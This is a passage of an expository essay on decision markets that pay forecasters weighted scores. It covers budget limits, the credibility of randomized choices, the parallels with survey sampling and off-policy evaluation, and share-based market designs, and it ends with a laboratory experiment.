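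The corollary is slightly too strong as stated. If an action's probability approaches zero only when its final forecast approaches the opening one, the sponsor owes less and less for that row, and the small divisor does no harm. The rule the same paper proposes for a decision maker with a limited budget works this way.

### Fitting the probabilities to a budget

A decision maker cannot lower the expected payment to forecasters by choosing one decision rule with full support over another. Chen and colleagues infer that the best rule for a risk-neutral decision maker takes the preferred action as often as the budget allows. For each action, the decision maker finds the outcome that would produce the largest total payment before weighting, and divides that payment by the budget b:

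minimum probability of a = max over ω of [s(P_a, ω) − s(P⁰_a, ω)] / b

Here P is the final report and P⁰ is the opening one. If the action has exactly this probability, the worst-case weighted payment is b. The approx-max rule gives every action its minimum probability and adds the remainder to the preferred action.

Suppose the market opens at even odds for each of two investments, and the forecasters end up almost certain that one will succeed and the other will fail. The largest unweighted payment is close to 1/2 for each. With a budget of 10 units, the company must give each investment at least a 5 percent chance of being chosen, so it can choose the better one with 95 percent probability. With a budget of 1 unit, each must have a 50 percent chance, so the company has to toss a coin. With less than 1 unit, the minimum probabilities add up to more than 100 percent, and no decision rule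 fits the budget.

Now suppose there are twenty projects, and the forecasters are almost certain that one will succeed and nineteen will fail. A budget of 10 units again requires giving each project at least a 5 percent chance of being chosen, and with twenty projects those chances add up to 100 percent. The company must therefore choose among the projects with equal chances, and the forecasts it has paid for have no influence on its choice.

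| Budget | Chance of the best action, two actions | Chance of the best action, twenty actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no rule fits | no rule fits |
| 1 | 50% | no rule fits |
| 10 | 95% | 5% |
| 20 | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| 190 | 99.7% | 95% |

The minimum probabilities add up to more than 1 exactly when the largest unweighted payments add up to more than b. The company would have to cover the same payments if it ran a separate prediction market on every action and all of them paid out. Observing only one outcome therefore doesn't reduce the budget needed for the forecasts. A company with only that minimum budget can't favour the best action unless it adds money.

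The formula also has the awkward effect of making the company try a project more often when it looks worse, because the company then owes more to the people who exposed it. Suppose a project opens at a 50 percent chance of success in a market with a budget of 10. The company must try it with a probability of 1.8 percent if the final forecast is 40 percent, and 4.8 percent if the final forecast is 10 percent. A realistic opening forecast reduces the problem. If the company already suspects that the project is poor and opens the market at 10 percent, it owes nothing for a final forecast of 10 percent.

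In that last case the formula gives a minimum probability of zero, which would violate full support, so the decision maker has to add a small floor. Any floor fits the budget because the total payment for an unchanged row is zero. Individual forecasters, however, can still owe large amounts. Suppose one forecaster raises the predicted chance of success for an unattractive project from 50 to 90 percent, and another brings it back to 51. The project's minimum probability of being drawn is then about 0.2 percent. If the company draws it and it fails, the first forecaster owes about 566 units, almost all of it to the second. The company stays within its own budget of 10 only if the first forecaster can pay.

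### Can the chance be made negligible?

Some advocates of conditional markets think that randomization costs almost nothing. The LessWrong forum post *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* defends futarchy, Hanson's proposal to let such markets guide government. It recommends choosing at random 0.1 percent of the time and cancelling all the bets the rest of the time. To keep traders interested, a sponsor who would have spent $10,000 subsidizing an ordinary market offers $10 million and gets it back if the bets are cancelled. The expected cost is still $10,000, and the post suggests that an insurer would take over the obligation for about $10,010.

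The argument is correct if the sponsor and the forecasters are all risk-neutral and have unlimited funds. The expected payment in the solar table is the same in every row, while the loss from exploration shrinks towards zero. When funds are limited, the remaining cost is keeping enough money available to make the payments.

An insurer with a single client would face a standard deviation of about $316,000 on an expected payout of $10,000. Pooling clients reduces the risk per client. A commenter on the post imagines a service with a million clients that earns $10 from each. Its total margin would be $10 million, but its total payout would have a standard deviation of $316 million, so without a higher price it would lose money almost half the time. Holding a reserve of three standard deviations for a year, at a cost of 5 percent, would add about $47 per client, which is still trivial. With a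 thousand clients, the same precaution would add about $1,500 to each $10,000 subsidy. A sponsor with no insurer who sets aside the possible $10 million payout gives up $500,000 a year in interest. The claim that the extra cost is small therefore depends on a large market for this kind of insurance, with independent draws.

A sponsor with a thousand decisions of its own could do without the insurer. Another suggestion in the discussion is to run all thousand markets and announce that exactly one, chosen at random, will count. The sponsor is then certain to make one large payment, and traders can back their bets in every market with the same money. The sponsor has to accept that it will make one of the thousand decisions at random.

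Forecasters also need funds if they must deposit enough to cover their worst possible loss. The solar expert has to deposit (2/3)/r to earn an expected 2/9. If the deposit is tied up for a year and could have earned 5 percent elsewhere, the expert needs solar to have at least a 15 percent chance to break even. If the bet is settled within a month, about 1.25 percent is enough. At a 0.1 percent chance and a year's wait, the expert gives up 33 units of interest for 0.22 units of expected profit. A participant in the LessWrong discussion raises the same objection, comparing such bets with government bonds. Other contracts can shift the risk from forecasters to the sponsor or to third parties, but they can't eliminate it.

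A company might instead scale down all the payments until the largest fits its budget. An honest report would still be the best one, since multiplying a score by a positive constant does not change which report is best, but the reward for accuracy would shrink. If the largest payment for the solar correction is capped at B, the expected payment is rB/3. With a cap of $10,000, the expert expects $1,667 when solar has a 50 percent chance, $167 at 5 percent, $33 at 1 percent and about $3 at 0.1 percent.

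In the model of Chen and colleagues, experts already have their beliefs and care only about the score, so even $3 is enough. But an expert who needs a week to study the solar plan will not do it for $33. Small rewards also leave the decision open to outside interests, such as those of the solar lobbyist who understates wind. With the 1 percent chance and the $10,000 budget, one unit of score is worth $150, so that lie costs the lobbyist only about $1.33. It is profitable for any lobbyist who would gain more than about $1.40 from a solar investment.

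Raising the payments may also undermine the assumption that the expert is risk neutral. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable when the expert's reward is relatively small, but a reward multiplied by 100 or 1,000 may not be small.

### Actions that are too dangerous to try

So far, the worst exploration could do was lower the chance of a profit by a few percentage points, but some options are much worse than that. In *Decision Markets Implementations*, Wang (2023) gives the example of a doctor who asks several specialists about two treatments. To keep the specialists honest about both, the doctor must sometimes give a patient the treatment with the worse forecast, which Wang remarks "appears to be unethical". Lowering the probability of choosing that treatment means fewer patients receive it, but doesn't make the choice easier to justify to those who do.

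Even where expected harm is the right measure, giving a harmful option a smaller probability increases the payment a forecast could require. Suppose the option would cause $1 billion of damage and a unit of score is worth $1,000. At one chance in a thousand, the expected damage is $1 million, and a forecast revision as large as the solar expert's could require a payment of about $667,000. At one chance in a million, the expected damage falls to $1,000, but the possible payment rises to about $667 million. The product of expected damage and possible payment is the same at every probability, so the decision maker cannot make both small without also reducing the reward for accuracy.

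The decision maker can leave a dangerous option off the list before the market opens. The proofs still hold, because the forecasters' reports don't affect the list. But then nobody can earn anything by showing that the option is safer than it looks, which may be the most valuable thing to know about an untested medicine or an unusual policy. If the decision maker instead waits for the forecasts and then removes the options that look dangerous, the rule no longer has full support. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), a paper on paying for advice given in ordinary language, still treats full support as necessary for strict incentives about every action, and lists other mechanisms as ways around the problem.

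### Would anyone carry out a bad draw?

The decision maker must also be willing to take whichever action is drawn. Chen and colleagues illustrated this problem in the conclusion of their 2011 paper with a project manager who will hire one of two developers, A or B. The market gives A a 60 percent chance of finishing on time and B an 80 percent chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70 percent. If the manager uses the mechanism, the draw will sometimes select A even though everyone agrees that B is better. Chen and colleagues call this "simply not credible behavior", since managers prefer faster developers.

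The manager already has the forecasts when the draw takes place, so hiring A would lower the chance of finishing on time by 10 percentage points without adding any information about which developer to choose. A manager who is hiring only once therefore has every reason to ignore the result, though one who expects to run many such markets has a reputation to protect.

Forecasters who expect the manager to ignore some unfavourable draws may start lying again. Suppose the manager promises to hire the better-looking developer with probability 95 percent and the other with probability 5 percent, but the expert believes the manager would honour an unfavourable draw only half the time and otherwise hire the favourite. The manager still divides each score by the stated probability. An honest report then has an expected net score of 0.010, half of what it would be if the manager always honoured the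 draw. If the expert instead reports both developers at about 73 percent, with A very slightly ahead, A becomes the favourite and the expected net score is about 0.014. In this example, lying gives a higher expected score whenever the expert thinks the manager would honour an unfavourable draw less than about 63 percent of the time.

A public draw, or one run by a third party, would assure forecasters that the probabilities are genuine, but it would not force the manager to hire A. A binding contract might, but the manager would have to sign it before knowing how bad the unlucky choice could look. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probability with which they would take each action, and the mechanism has to divide by those probabilities. Chen and colleagues expected that decision markets would probably need a more credible mechanism before anyone could use them.

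## The same weighting in survey sampling and off-policy evaluation (1952 to 2026)

Statisticians had been dividing by probabilities for almost sixty years before researchers applied the idea to decision markets. They first did so to estimate totals from samples in which some units were more likely to be selected than others, and later to evaluate new ways of making decisions using records of old ones. They had the same problem with large and variable weights, and developed several remedies. A decision maker has to choose among these remedies carefully, because some make it profitable again for forecasters to lie.

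### Samples with unequal chances

A statistician who wants to know the total output of a country's farms cannot visit them all, and may prefer to visit large farms more often than small ones. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave a general technique for samples of this kind. If unit k has a probability π_k of being in the sample, and y_k is the quantity measured, the estimate of the total is

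Σ y_k / π_k

summed over the units in the sample. Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, suggest thinking of the weight 1/π_k as the number of units in the population that the sampled unit represents. A farm with a 1 in 20 chance of selection stands for twenty farms.

To see that the estimate is right on average, let δ_k be 1 if the sample includes unit k and 0 otherwise. The estimate is then the sum of δ_k y_k/π_k over the whole population. The average value of δ_k is π_k, so each term averages y_k, and these averages add up to the true total. The proof relies only on the randomness of the selection, so it holds however the quantities y_k came about. The proof fails if some π_k is zero, because that unit can never contribute to the estimate.

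An estimate can be right on average and still be far from the truth every time. Basu (1971), in *The Circus Example*, imagined a circus owner who wants to know the total weight of 50 elephants but will weigh only one. The owner would like to weigh Sambo, who was of average weight three years ago, and multiply by 50. Instead he agrees to a random draw that selects Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other elephants with probability 1/4900. Suppose every elephant weighs 4 tonnes, so the herd weighs 200. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is about 4 tonnes if the draw selects Sambo and 19,600 tonnes if it selects any other elephant. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average 200 tonnes.

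A decision market is much like the circus. The population is the list of actions, and each action's y is the score a forecast would earn if the decision maker took that action. The selection probability is R(a), and the sample is always one action. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total score is therefore s(P_a, ω)/R(a), the payment that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011.

### Slot machines and logged decisions

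In the mid-1990s, Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire used the same weights for the adversarial bandit problem. A gambler repeatedly chooses one of several slot machines and sees only what that machine pays, while an opponent may have arranged the payouts in any pattern. After each round, their algorithm credits the chosen machine with its payout divided by the probability of choosing it, and the others with nothing. On average, each machine's credits add up to what it would have paid if the gambler had played it in every round. The algorithm also keeps a small chance of playing every machine, for the same reason that a decision market needs full support.

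Off-policy evaluation applies the weights to records that already exist. A policy here is a rule that gives each action a probability, depending on the circumstances. Suppose a music service wants to know how well a new policy for recommending songs would do, but has only the records of its old one. Each record contains the song recommended, a reward r (1 if the user played the song, 0 if not), and the propensity e(a), which is the probability with which the old policy chose that song for that user. If the new policy would have chosen it with probability t(a), the estimate of the new policy's average reward from n records is

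(1/n) Σ [t(a)/e(a)] r

This is inverse propensity weighting. The proof is the same cancellation as before. If μ(a) is the average reward from recommending song a to a given user, the expected value of one term is

Σ e(a) [t(a)/e(a)] μ(a) = Σ t(a) μ(a)

where the sums run over all the songs, and the right-hand side is what the new policy would earn.

The estimate requires some overlap between the two policies. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, distinguish weak overlap, where the old policy gives a positive chance to every action the new one might take, from strong overlap, where it gives a positive chance to every possible action. With strong overlap, the same records can be used to evaluate any new policy. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization*, make the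 even stronger assumption that no propensity falls below a fixed positive minimum.

Each of these elements has a counterpart in the scoring mechanism.

| Off-policy evaluation | Weighted scores for forecasts |
|---|---|
| Propensity e(a) | Probability R(a) |
| Reward r | Score s(P_a, ω), or the net score in a market |
| New policy t(a) | Every action counted once |
| Strong overlap | Full support |
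| n records | Usually a single decision |

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, make the connection explicit by calling the 2011 payment an inverse probability weighted score. They prove again that full support and a strictly proper scoring rule are enough to make the payment strictly proper.

The third row of the table also helps explain the flaw in Hanson's original scheme. Paying the plain score means setting t(a) equal to R(a), which makes every weight 1. The payment is then a good estimate of how well the forecaster did on the actions the company tends to take, but the forecaster's report influences which actions those are. Counting every action once gives the forecaster a target that the report can't change.

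### The data can respond

Douglas and colleagues point out that research on off-policy evaluation typically treats the data as fixed. If a user skipped a song last month, an analyst's new formula cannot change that. In a decision market, however, the "reward" is the score of a report, and the forecaster knows the formula when writing the report. The report can also change the propensities.

This affects what counts as a good estimator. Analysts usually judge an estimator by its mean squared error, which is its squared bias plus its variance, so they will accept a little bias for a large reduction in variance. A risk-neutral forecaster is indifferent to variance. A bias that is the same for every report, like a flat bonus of $5, is also harmless. But a bias that varies with the report, even one that analysts would consider small, can give the forecaster a reason to misreport.

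An estimate can also have a low mean squared error and be worthless. Douglas and colleagues describe an old policy that never takes any action the new policy would choose. The estimate of the new policy's value is then always zero, which contains no information but on small samples can be closer to the truth, on average, than an unbiased but highly variable estimate. Similarly, a decision maker who always pays forecasters nothing removes all variance from the payments but gives forecasters no reason to be accurate.

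### Clipped weights

The most direct remedy for large weights is to limit them, which statisticians call clipping. *From Weighting to Modeling* (2026) traces the practice back to work by Ionides in 2008. Suppose the decision maker never multiplies a score by more than M. The weight for action a is then the smaller of 1/R(a) and M. Since the draw selects a with probability R(a), the expected payment counts the forecast for a with an effective weight of

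min(1, M R(a))

The cap changes nothing as long as R(a) is at least 1/M. Below that level, the effective weight falls in proportion to R(a), and the forecaster can again gain by steering the decision.

Suppose the expert wants to lower the solar forecast from 2/3 to 1/3 and agrees with the market's 2/5 for wind. If the company takes the better-looking investment with probability 90 percent, the largest weight is 10. An honest report makes wind the favourite, so if the company caps the weights at 5, the correction to the solar forecast counts only half and the expert expects a payment of 0.11. If the expert instead reports just under 1/3 for wind, solar becomes the favourite and the correction counts in full. At full weight, the false wind forecast would reduce the expected payment by 0.009, but the cap halves this loss. The expert therefore expects 0.218, nearly twice the payment for honesty.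 Even with a cap of 9.5, only 5 percent below the largest weight, lying pays slightly more than honesty, 0.214 against 0.211.

Other versions of clipping discard large weights. The estimator of Liu and colleagues replaces the observed reward with a model's prediction whenever the weight would exceed a threshold. If the company discarded every score with a weight above 5, the expert would expect 0 for an honest report and 2/9 for claiming that wind has no chance, the same figures as in Hanson's scheme.

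Replacing the missing score with a prediction does not remove the expert's incentive to misreport. If the company predicts the score from the expert's report, the expert gains by claiming to be certain, because the predicted quadratic score is highest for forecasts of 0 or 1. If the company instead uses its own beliefs about the investment, the expert does best by repeating those beliefs.

Clipping can be very useful where nobody can respond to the formula. High variance is a particular problem when an analyst compares many policies and picks the one with the highest estimate, because a poor policy with few relevant records can look excellent by luck. In a toy example with 1,000 records, Liu and colleagues found that an analyst who did this would choose the worse of two policies 36.5 percent of the time. In another simulation, where the old policy chose the worst of three treatments only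 1.5 percent of the time, policies learned with plain inverse propensity weighting did not improve as the number of records grew from 400 to 1,000. Clipping gave better results than either of the standard methods.

They also tried the methods on data from a randomized trial in which some farming households attended an intensive information session about weather insurance. The goal was to learn which households to invite, assuming that each sale earns 100 RMB and each session costs 15 RMB. The policy learned with clipping earned 46.71 RMB per household, compared with 38.87 for plain weighting. A doubly robust method, which keeps all the weights but combines them with predictions, earned 46.12. Clipping and the doubly robust method both did much better than plain weighting, but the difference between them is too small to tell which is better from one split of one data set. The researchers measured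 these earnings with plain inverse propensity weighting because it is unbiased when the treatment probabilities are known.

A decision maker who wants no weight above M can instead keep every R(a) at 1/M or higher. No weight then needs clipping, and forecasters have no reason to lie.

### Self-normalized weights

With few records, the weights in a sample may happen to add up to much more or much less than they should. Self-normalization corrects for this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. If w is the weight of a record, the estimate is

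Σ w r / Σ w

Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe self-normalisation as a standard tool, known to survey statisticians as the Hájek estimator. It is biased, but the bias shrinks as the number of records grows.

Plain weighting can perform badly when there are many possible actions. Iguchi and Kishimoto (2026), in *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior*, simulated a service that shows each user a ranked list of items. Each action is a whole list, so the number of possible actions grows rapidly as lists get longer, and each list becomes rare. The variance of plain inverse propensity weighting was 1.4 with 32,000 records and lists of eight items, but 796 with 8,000 records and lists of fourteen items. Having fewer records explains only a fourfold increase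 in variance.

A more refined method computes each weight only from the items that affect a particular click and also self-normalizes the weights. Its variance on the longest lists was 6.5. Its squared bias was 4.0, compared with 0.7 for plain weighting. That is an excellent trade for an analyst, although the simulation does not separate the effects of self-normalizing and of the narrower weights.

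Self-normalizing would defeat the purpose of weighting scores in a decision market. With a single decision, the sum contains only one weight, which cancels, so the forecaster receives the plain score r, as in Hanson's scheme.

More decisions help only slowly. Suppose the expert faces several independent copies of the solar and wind decision, and the company pays the self-normalized average net score for each copy, multiplied by two because there are two actions. With two copies, an honest expert expects 0.08 per decision, while an expert who always reports wind at just under 1/3 expects 0.36. The lie remains more profitable until there are about 115 copies. An analyst might well regard the bias as negligible long before then, but the lie sacrifices very little expected score, so even a small bias can make it profitable.

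### Baselines and doubly robust estimation

A third remedy is to subtract a predicted score before applying the weight, and to add the prediction back afterwards without a weight. The decision maker chooses a baseline c_a for each action before the draw. If the draw then selects action a, the forecaster receives

Σ c_b + [s(P_a, ω) − c_a] / R(a)

where the sum runs over all the actions b. Compared with the simple weighted score, this adds c_a(1 − 1/R(a)) for the action drawn and c_b for every other action. To find the average effect of one baseline, multiply by the probabilities that the draw does and does not select its action:

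R(a) c_a (1 − 1/R(a)) + (1 − R(a)) c_a = 0

The average is zero whatever the forecaster reports or believes, so the honest report remains the unique best one.

The baseline can even depend on the forecaster's own report and on R, but not on the draw or the outcome. Jeunen and Gupta describe a similar restriction in off-policy evaluation, where a baseline fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, but one computed from the same records as the estimate introduces a bias of order 1/n. Analysts can avoid this bias by computing the baseline from one part of the records and applying it to the rest. A decision maker can avoid it by setting the baselines after the last forecast and before the draw.

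When the baseline is a model's prediction of the reward, statisticians call the method doubly robust, because the estimate is unbiased if either the propensities or the predictions are correct. *From Weighting to Modeling* traces the method to work by Robins and colleagues in 1994 and dates its first application to policy evaluation to 2011, the same year as the decision market mechanism.

The payments that Chen and colleagues characterized in 2014 already include this form. Their general formula is G(P) − G′ : P + G′(a, ω)/R(a), where G is a convex function and G′ is a table of its slopes. Let g be the convex function behind the ordinary score s, and let G(P) be the sum of g(P_a) over all the actions. The scores s(P_a, ω) are then one valid table of slopes. Adding a constant to a row of slopes gives another valid table, so the slopes can also be s(P_a, ω) − c_a. The expected score of an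 honest forecast for action a is g(P_a), which gives

G′ : P = Σ [g(P_a) − c_a] = G(P) − Σ c_a

The first two terms of the formula therefore add up to Σ c_a, and the last is [s(P_a, ω) − c_a]/R(a). Their sum is the payment with baselines. In a market, the baseline for a net score is the difference between the baselines for two successive reports.

This also explains why the unshifted slopes 2P_a(ω) produce such large payments. They correspond to a baseline of −Σ P_a(ω)², which has the right size but the wrong sign. For a single honest expert in the energy example, with a 10 percent chance of solar, the standard deviation of the payment is 3.2 with this baseline, 1.8 with no baseline (the simple weighted score), and 1.0 with the sign corrected so that each baseline equals the expected score. The mean is 1.08 in all three cases.

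### How much a baseline helps

Liu and colleagues give an exact formula for the variance when only one action matters. Let m and v be the mean and variance of the net score before weighting. With a baseline of c, the variance of the payment is

v/R(a) + (1/R(a) − 1)(m − c)²

Setting c equal to m removes the second term. The first term remains, because no prediction can remove the uncertainty about the outcome itself, and this term still grows without limit as R(a) approaches zero.

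The benefit therefore depends on how predictable the net score is. In the solar example, the net score is plus or minus 2/3, with a mean of 2/9. Its mean square is 0.44 and its variance is 0.40, so the best possible baseline lowers the variance of the payment only from about 0.44/R(a) to 0.40/R(a). If the market starts at even odds that solar will make a profit, and an expert who is almost sure it will fail lowers that forecast to 1 percent, the net score is close to 0.5 in 99 cases out of 100. Its mean square is 0.27 and its variance is 0.038, so the baseline removes about six-sevenths of the payment's variance.

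The table compares the two cases when solar has a 5 percent chance of being chosen.

| Payment to the expert | Solar example, no baseline | Solar example, baseline | Near-certain expert, no baseline | Near-certain expert, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the company chooses wind | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Largest loss | 13.3 | 17.6 | 29.2 | 38.3 |
| Standard deviation | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.9 |

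With a baseline, an expert who reports bad news about solar usually receives something, instead of usually receiving nothing. But the largest loss is about a third higher in both cases, so the expert needs a larger deposit.

The deposit matters more when the decision maker computes the baseline from the forecaster's own report. Suppose the market has solar at 2/3 and wind at 2/5, and the company will choose wind with probability 5 percent. An expert who agrees with both forecasts gains nothing by telling the truth. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance, the expected net score would be 0.32 if that claim were true. The expert receives 0.32 with probability 98 percent and owes 31.7 with probability 2 percent, when the company chooses wind and makes a profit, so the lie loses 0.32 on average. But if the expert can forfeit a deposit of less than about 15.7 instead of paying the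 full loss, the lie is profitable. Without the baseline, a deposit of 9.6 would be enough to deter it.

A poor baseline can also increase the variance. In the solar example, the baseline reduces the variance only if it lies between 0 and 4/9. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that doubly robust estimation is not guaranteed to reduce variance either, and that plain weighting sometimes does better in practice.

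In the ranking simulations of Iguchi and Kishimoto, adding predictions to the refined, self-normalized method lowered its mean squared error by 91 percent for lists of four items, but by only 37 percent (from 10.6 to 6.6) for lists of fourteen. Predictions helped least where the weights were most extreme. These results come only from synthetic data, and Iguchi and Kishimoto say tests on real records are still needed.

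Decision makers give up little by using baselines instead of self-normalization. Jeunen and Gupta proved that with many records, self-normalizing is equivalent to using the new policy's true average reward as a single baseline for every action. That baseline is generally not the best constant, and the best constant gives an error at least as small. They still regard self-normalization as a convenient default for very small samples, where it most damages a forecaster's incentives.

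### Choosing the probabilities

Once the baseline is as good as it can be, the only way to reduce the variance further is to change the probabilities. Analysts who control how their data are collected can do the same. Douglas and colleagues simulated a service with 10,000 items and a new policy that recommends only the ten best. They collected data either by recommending all 10,000 items equally often or by recommending only the ten that looked best according to rough estimates. The second method was as accurate with 1,000 observations as the first was with 100,000.

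Most of that gain is unavailable to a decision market. The second method works because the new policy chooses from only a few of the items, so the analyst can ignore the rest. A decision maker who wants honest forecasts for every action has to count every action. For the same reason, a decision market cannot use another of their findings, that leaving some actions out of the data can reduce the mean squared error. This happens because leaving an action out adds a limited bias, while including it at a tiny probability can make the variance arbitrarily large.

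Their rule for choosing the probabilities does carry over. When the analyst knows the new policy's probability t(a) of choosing each action and the action's average reward μ(a), the best data come from choosing each action with a probability proportional to t(a)√μ(a). Suppose users play one song 90 percent of the time when it is recommended and another 10 percent of the time, and the new policy would recommend the less popular song 90 percent of the time. The best way to evaluate the policy is to recommend the less popular song 75 percent of the time.

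For weighted scores without a baseline, the corresponding rule makes R(a) proportional to the square root of the expected squared net score for action a. The decision maker can apply it after seeing the final report without affecting anyone's incentives, as long as every action keeps some chance of being chosen. This approach also benefits a music service's users, because the songs that give the best data tend to be ones they like. In a decision market, however, the "reward" is the forecaster's score, which is unrelated to whether the investment makes money. The expert in the solar example changed only the solar forecast, so under this rule the company would choose solar almost every time, even though wind is the better investment.

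## Trading securities and sharing the risk (2021)

Baselines and well-chosen probabilities make payments less erratic, but a forecaster still has to state a table of probabilities and leave a deposit to cover losses that depend on the final report. People who use prediction markets are more familiar with buying shares. The share prices serve as the forecasts, and buyers can never lose more than they paid.

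In 2011 Chen and colleagues wrote that a share-trading version of their market would need contracts with "variable payouts or large upfront costs". They thought both undesirable and left the design of a more natural contract to others. Wenlong Wang and Thomas Pfeiffer addressed this problem in *Securities Based Decision Markets* and accepted the variable payouts.

### How the shares work

The company opens a market for each investment and sells shares in each possible outcome through an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. A share in outcome ω under action a pays 1/R(a) if the company takes a and ω follows, and nothing otherwise. If solar had a 5 percent chance of being chosen, a winning solar share pays 20. Under Hanson's proposal, the company would refund bets on an investment it did not make, but here it keeps the money.

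Suppose a trader buys d_a(ω) shares in each outcome under action a and pays K_a for them in total. Every strictly proper scoring rule has a matching price formula that gives

d_a(ω) − K_a = s(P_a, ω) − s(P′_a, ω)

where P′_a and P_a are the market's prices before and after the trade. The left side is the profit on ordinary $1 shares, and the right side is the familiar net score. Under the quadratic score, the expert who lowers the solar forecast from 2/3 to 1/3 buys 4/3 shares in a solar loss at an average price of 1/2, for a total of 2/3. With $1 shares the expert would gain or lose 2/3, as before.

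In the decision market, the trader's expected profit is

Σ R(a) Σ Q_a(ω) d_a(ω)/R(a) − Σ K_a = Σ Σ Q_a(ω) [d_a(ω) − K_a]

R(a) cancels, and the bracket on the right is the net score, so the trader expects the same profit as in the scoring version. A trader does not know when buying how much a winning share will pay, but on average the share is worth Q_a(ω) whatever R(a) turns out to be. No other payout would do. If a winning share paid v(a), the expected profit would change by

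Σ [R(a)v(a) − 1] Σ Q_a(ω) d_a(ω)

which is zero for every possible trade only if v(a) = 1/R(a).

### A lottery on the draw

The profit a trader actually receives can be very different from the weighted score. If the company takes action a and sees outcome ω, the trader's profit is

[s(P_a, ω) − s(P′_a, ω)]/R(a) + [K_a/R(a) − Σ K_b]

where the last sum runs over all the actions. The first part is the weighted score. The second part is what the trader would get from buying a lottery ticket on each action, which costs K_b and returns K_b/R(b) with probability R(b). These tickets have an average profit of zero and depend only on the draw.

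The table shows the solar expert's profit when solar has a 5 percent chance of being chosen.

| Case | Probability | Weighted score | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses wind | 95% | 0 | −0.67 |
| Solar, loss | 3.3% | 13.3 | 26.0 |
| Solar, profit | 1.7% | −13.3 | −0.67 |
| Mean | | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Standard deviation | | 3.0 | 4.8 |

The expert can now lose at most 0.67, but loses that much about 97 percent of the time. In off-policy evaluation terms, buying shares is equivalent to using −K_a as the baseline for each action. This baseline has the wrong sign for an expert who expects to gain, so it increases the variance.

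Shares greatly reduce the money that traders must tie up. At 5 percent interest, a year-long deposit for weighted scores was worthwhile only if solar had at least a 15 percent chance. With shares, the expert ties up 0.67 and gives up about 0.03 in interest for an expected profit of 0.22, no matter how small solar's chance is. Traders also cannot default, because they pay up front.

Traders can change the size of the lottery by trading bundles, which contain one share in every outcome under an action. A bundle costs 1 and pays 1/R(a) if the company takes the action, and trading it leaves the prices unchanged. An expert who sells 2/3 of a solar bundle short, taking the money now and promising the payout, receives the weighted score. Selling 8/9 of a bundle gives the baseline with the lowest variance. After either sale, the expert can again lose far more than the original stake.

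### Moving the worst-case loss

Wang and Pfeiffer compared the possible losses in their example, which uses the logarithmic score. One forecaster moves the probability of the first outcome from 50 percent to 88 percent under the first action and to 27 percent under the second. A trader makes the same change by buying two shares in the first outcome under the first action and one share in the second outcome under the second action. The two shares cost 1.43 together and the single share costs 0.62, so the trader risks 2.05 in total.

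| Worst-case loss | First action has 5% chance | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted scores: forecaster | 28.7 | 2.9 | 12.4 |
| Weighted scores: creator | 11.3 | 1.1 | 7.6 |
| Trader buys shares: trader | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Trader buys shares: creator | 37.9 | 1.9 | 17.9 |
| Trader sells shares: trader | 39.1 | 3.1 | 19.1 |
| Trader sells shares: creator | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

When traders buy shares, the market's creator cannot bound its loss in advance, even with a fixed minimum probability for every action, because traders can buy any number of shares. Suppose one trader buys two shares in the first outcome, and another buys two in the second and returns the price to one half. The creator has collected 2 units and owes 40 if it draws an action that had a 5 percent chance, a loss of 38, although the forecast has not changed. Ten such round trips would raise the possible loss to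 380. With weighted scores, the traders' net scores would cancel and the creator would owe nothing. The creator could limit the number of shares on sale, but traders might then be unable to move the forecast.

The last two rows of the table show a design in which the creator owes nothing after the trades. Traders make their forecasts only by selling shares to the creator. To raise the forecast for the first outcome to 88 percent, the trader sells two shares in the second outcome. The creator pays the trader 0.95 for all the shares in the example and can lose no more than that. The trader must pay up to 40 if the first action had a 5 percent chance and the draw selects it.

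The third possibility is an outside insurer who trades only in bundles. In the example, regular traders buy shares as before, and the insurer sells the creator two bundles for the first action and one for the second, for a total of 3 units. If the first action has a 5 percent chance of being drawn, the insurer loses 37 when it is drawn and gains 1.95 otherwise, which averages to zero. The creator's worst-case loss is again 0.95, and the trader's is still 2.05. The insurer needs no opinion about the outcomes, because a bundle pays the same whichever outcome occurs.

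Wang and Pfeiffer accept that insurers might not do this for free, but think a small fee could be worthwhile because it would let the creator take the favourite action more often. The insurer would want someone other than the creator to conduct the draw, because a creator who has bought the bundles receives 40 from the insurer whenever the first action is drawn, but owes it to the trader only if the first outcome follows.

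### A laboratory test

ElKashef (2023), in *An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets*, tested these shares with 96 participants in Auckland. Each market concerned two urns, each containing mostly red or mostly blue balls. Four people each saw one ball, two people per urn, and then traded for one minute. In one version, shares in both urns paid out. In another, only shares in the urn with the higher red price paid out. In the third, the computer chose that urn with 75 percent probability and the other with 25 percent, and winning shares in the chosen urn paid $1.33 or $4, respectively.

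The final prices differed from the ideal statistical forecast by an average of 20 percentage points when both urns paid, 25 when only the favourite did, and 22 with the random draw. Only the difference between the first two was statistically significant. The differences were larger when both people who had seen a ball from an urn had seen a blue one, which was bad news about that urn. The average errors were then 13, 31 and 23 points, and the random draw was significantly better than always choosing the favourite. If only the favourite pays, buying blue shares makes it less likely that those shares will count, and ElKashef suggests that traders avoided them for this reason.

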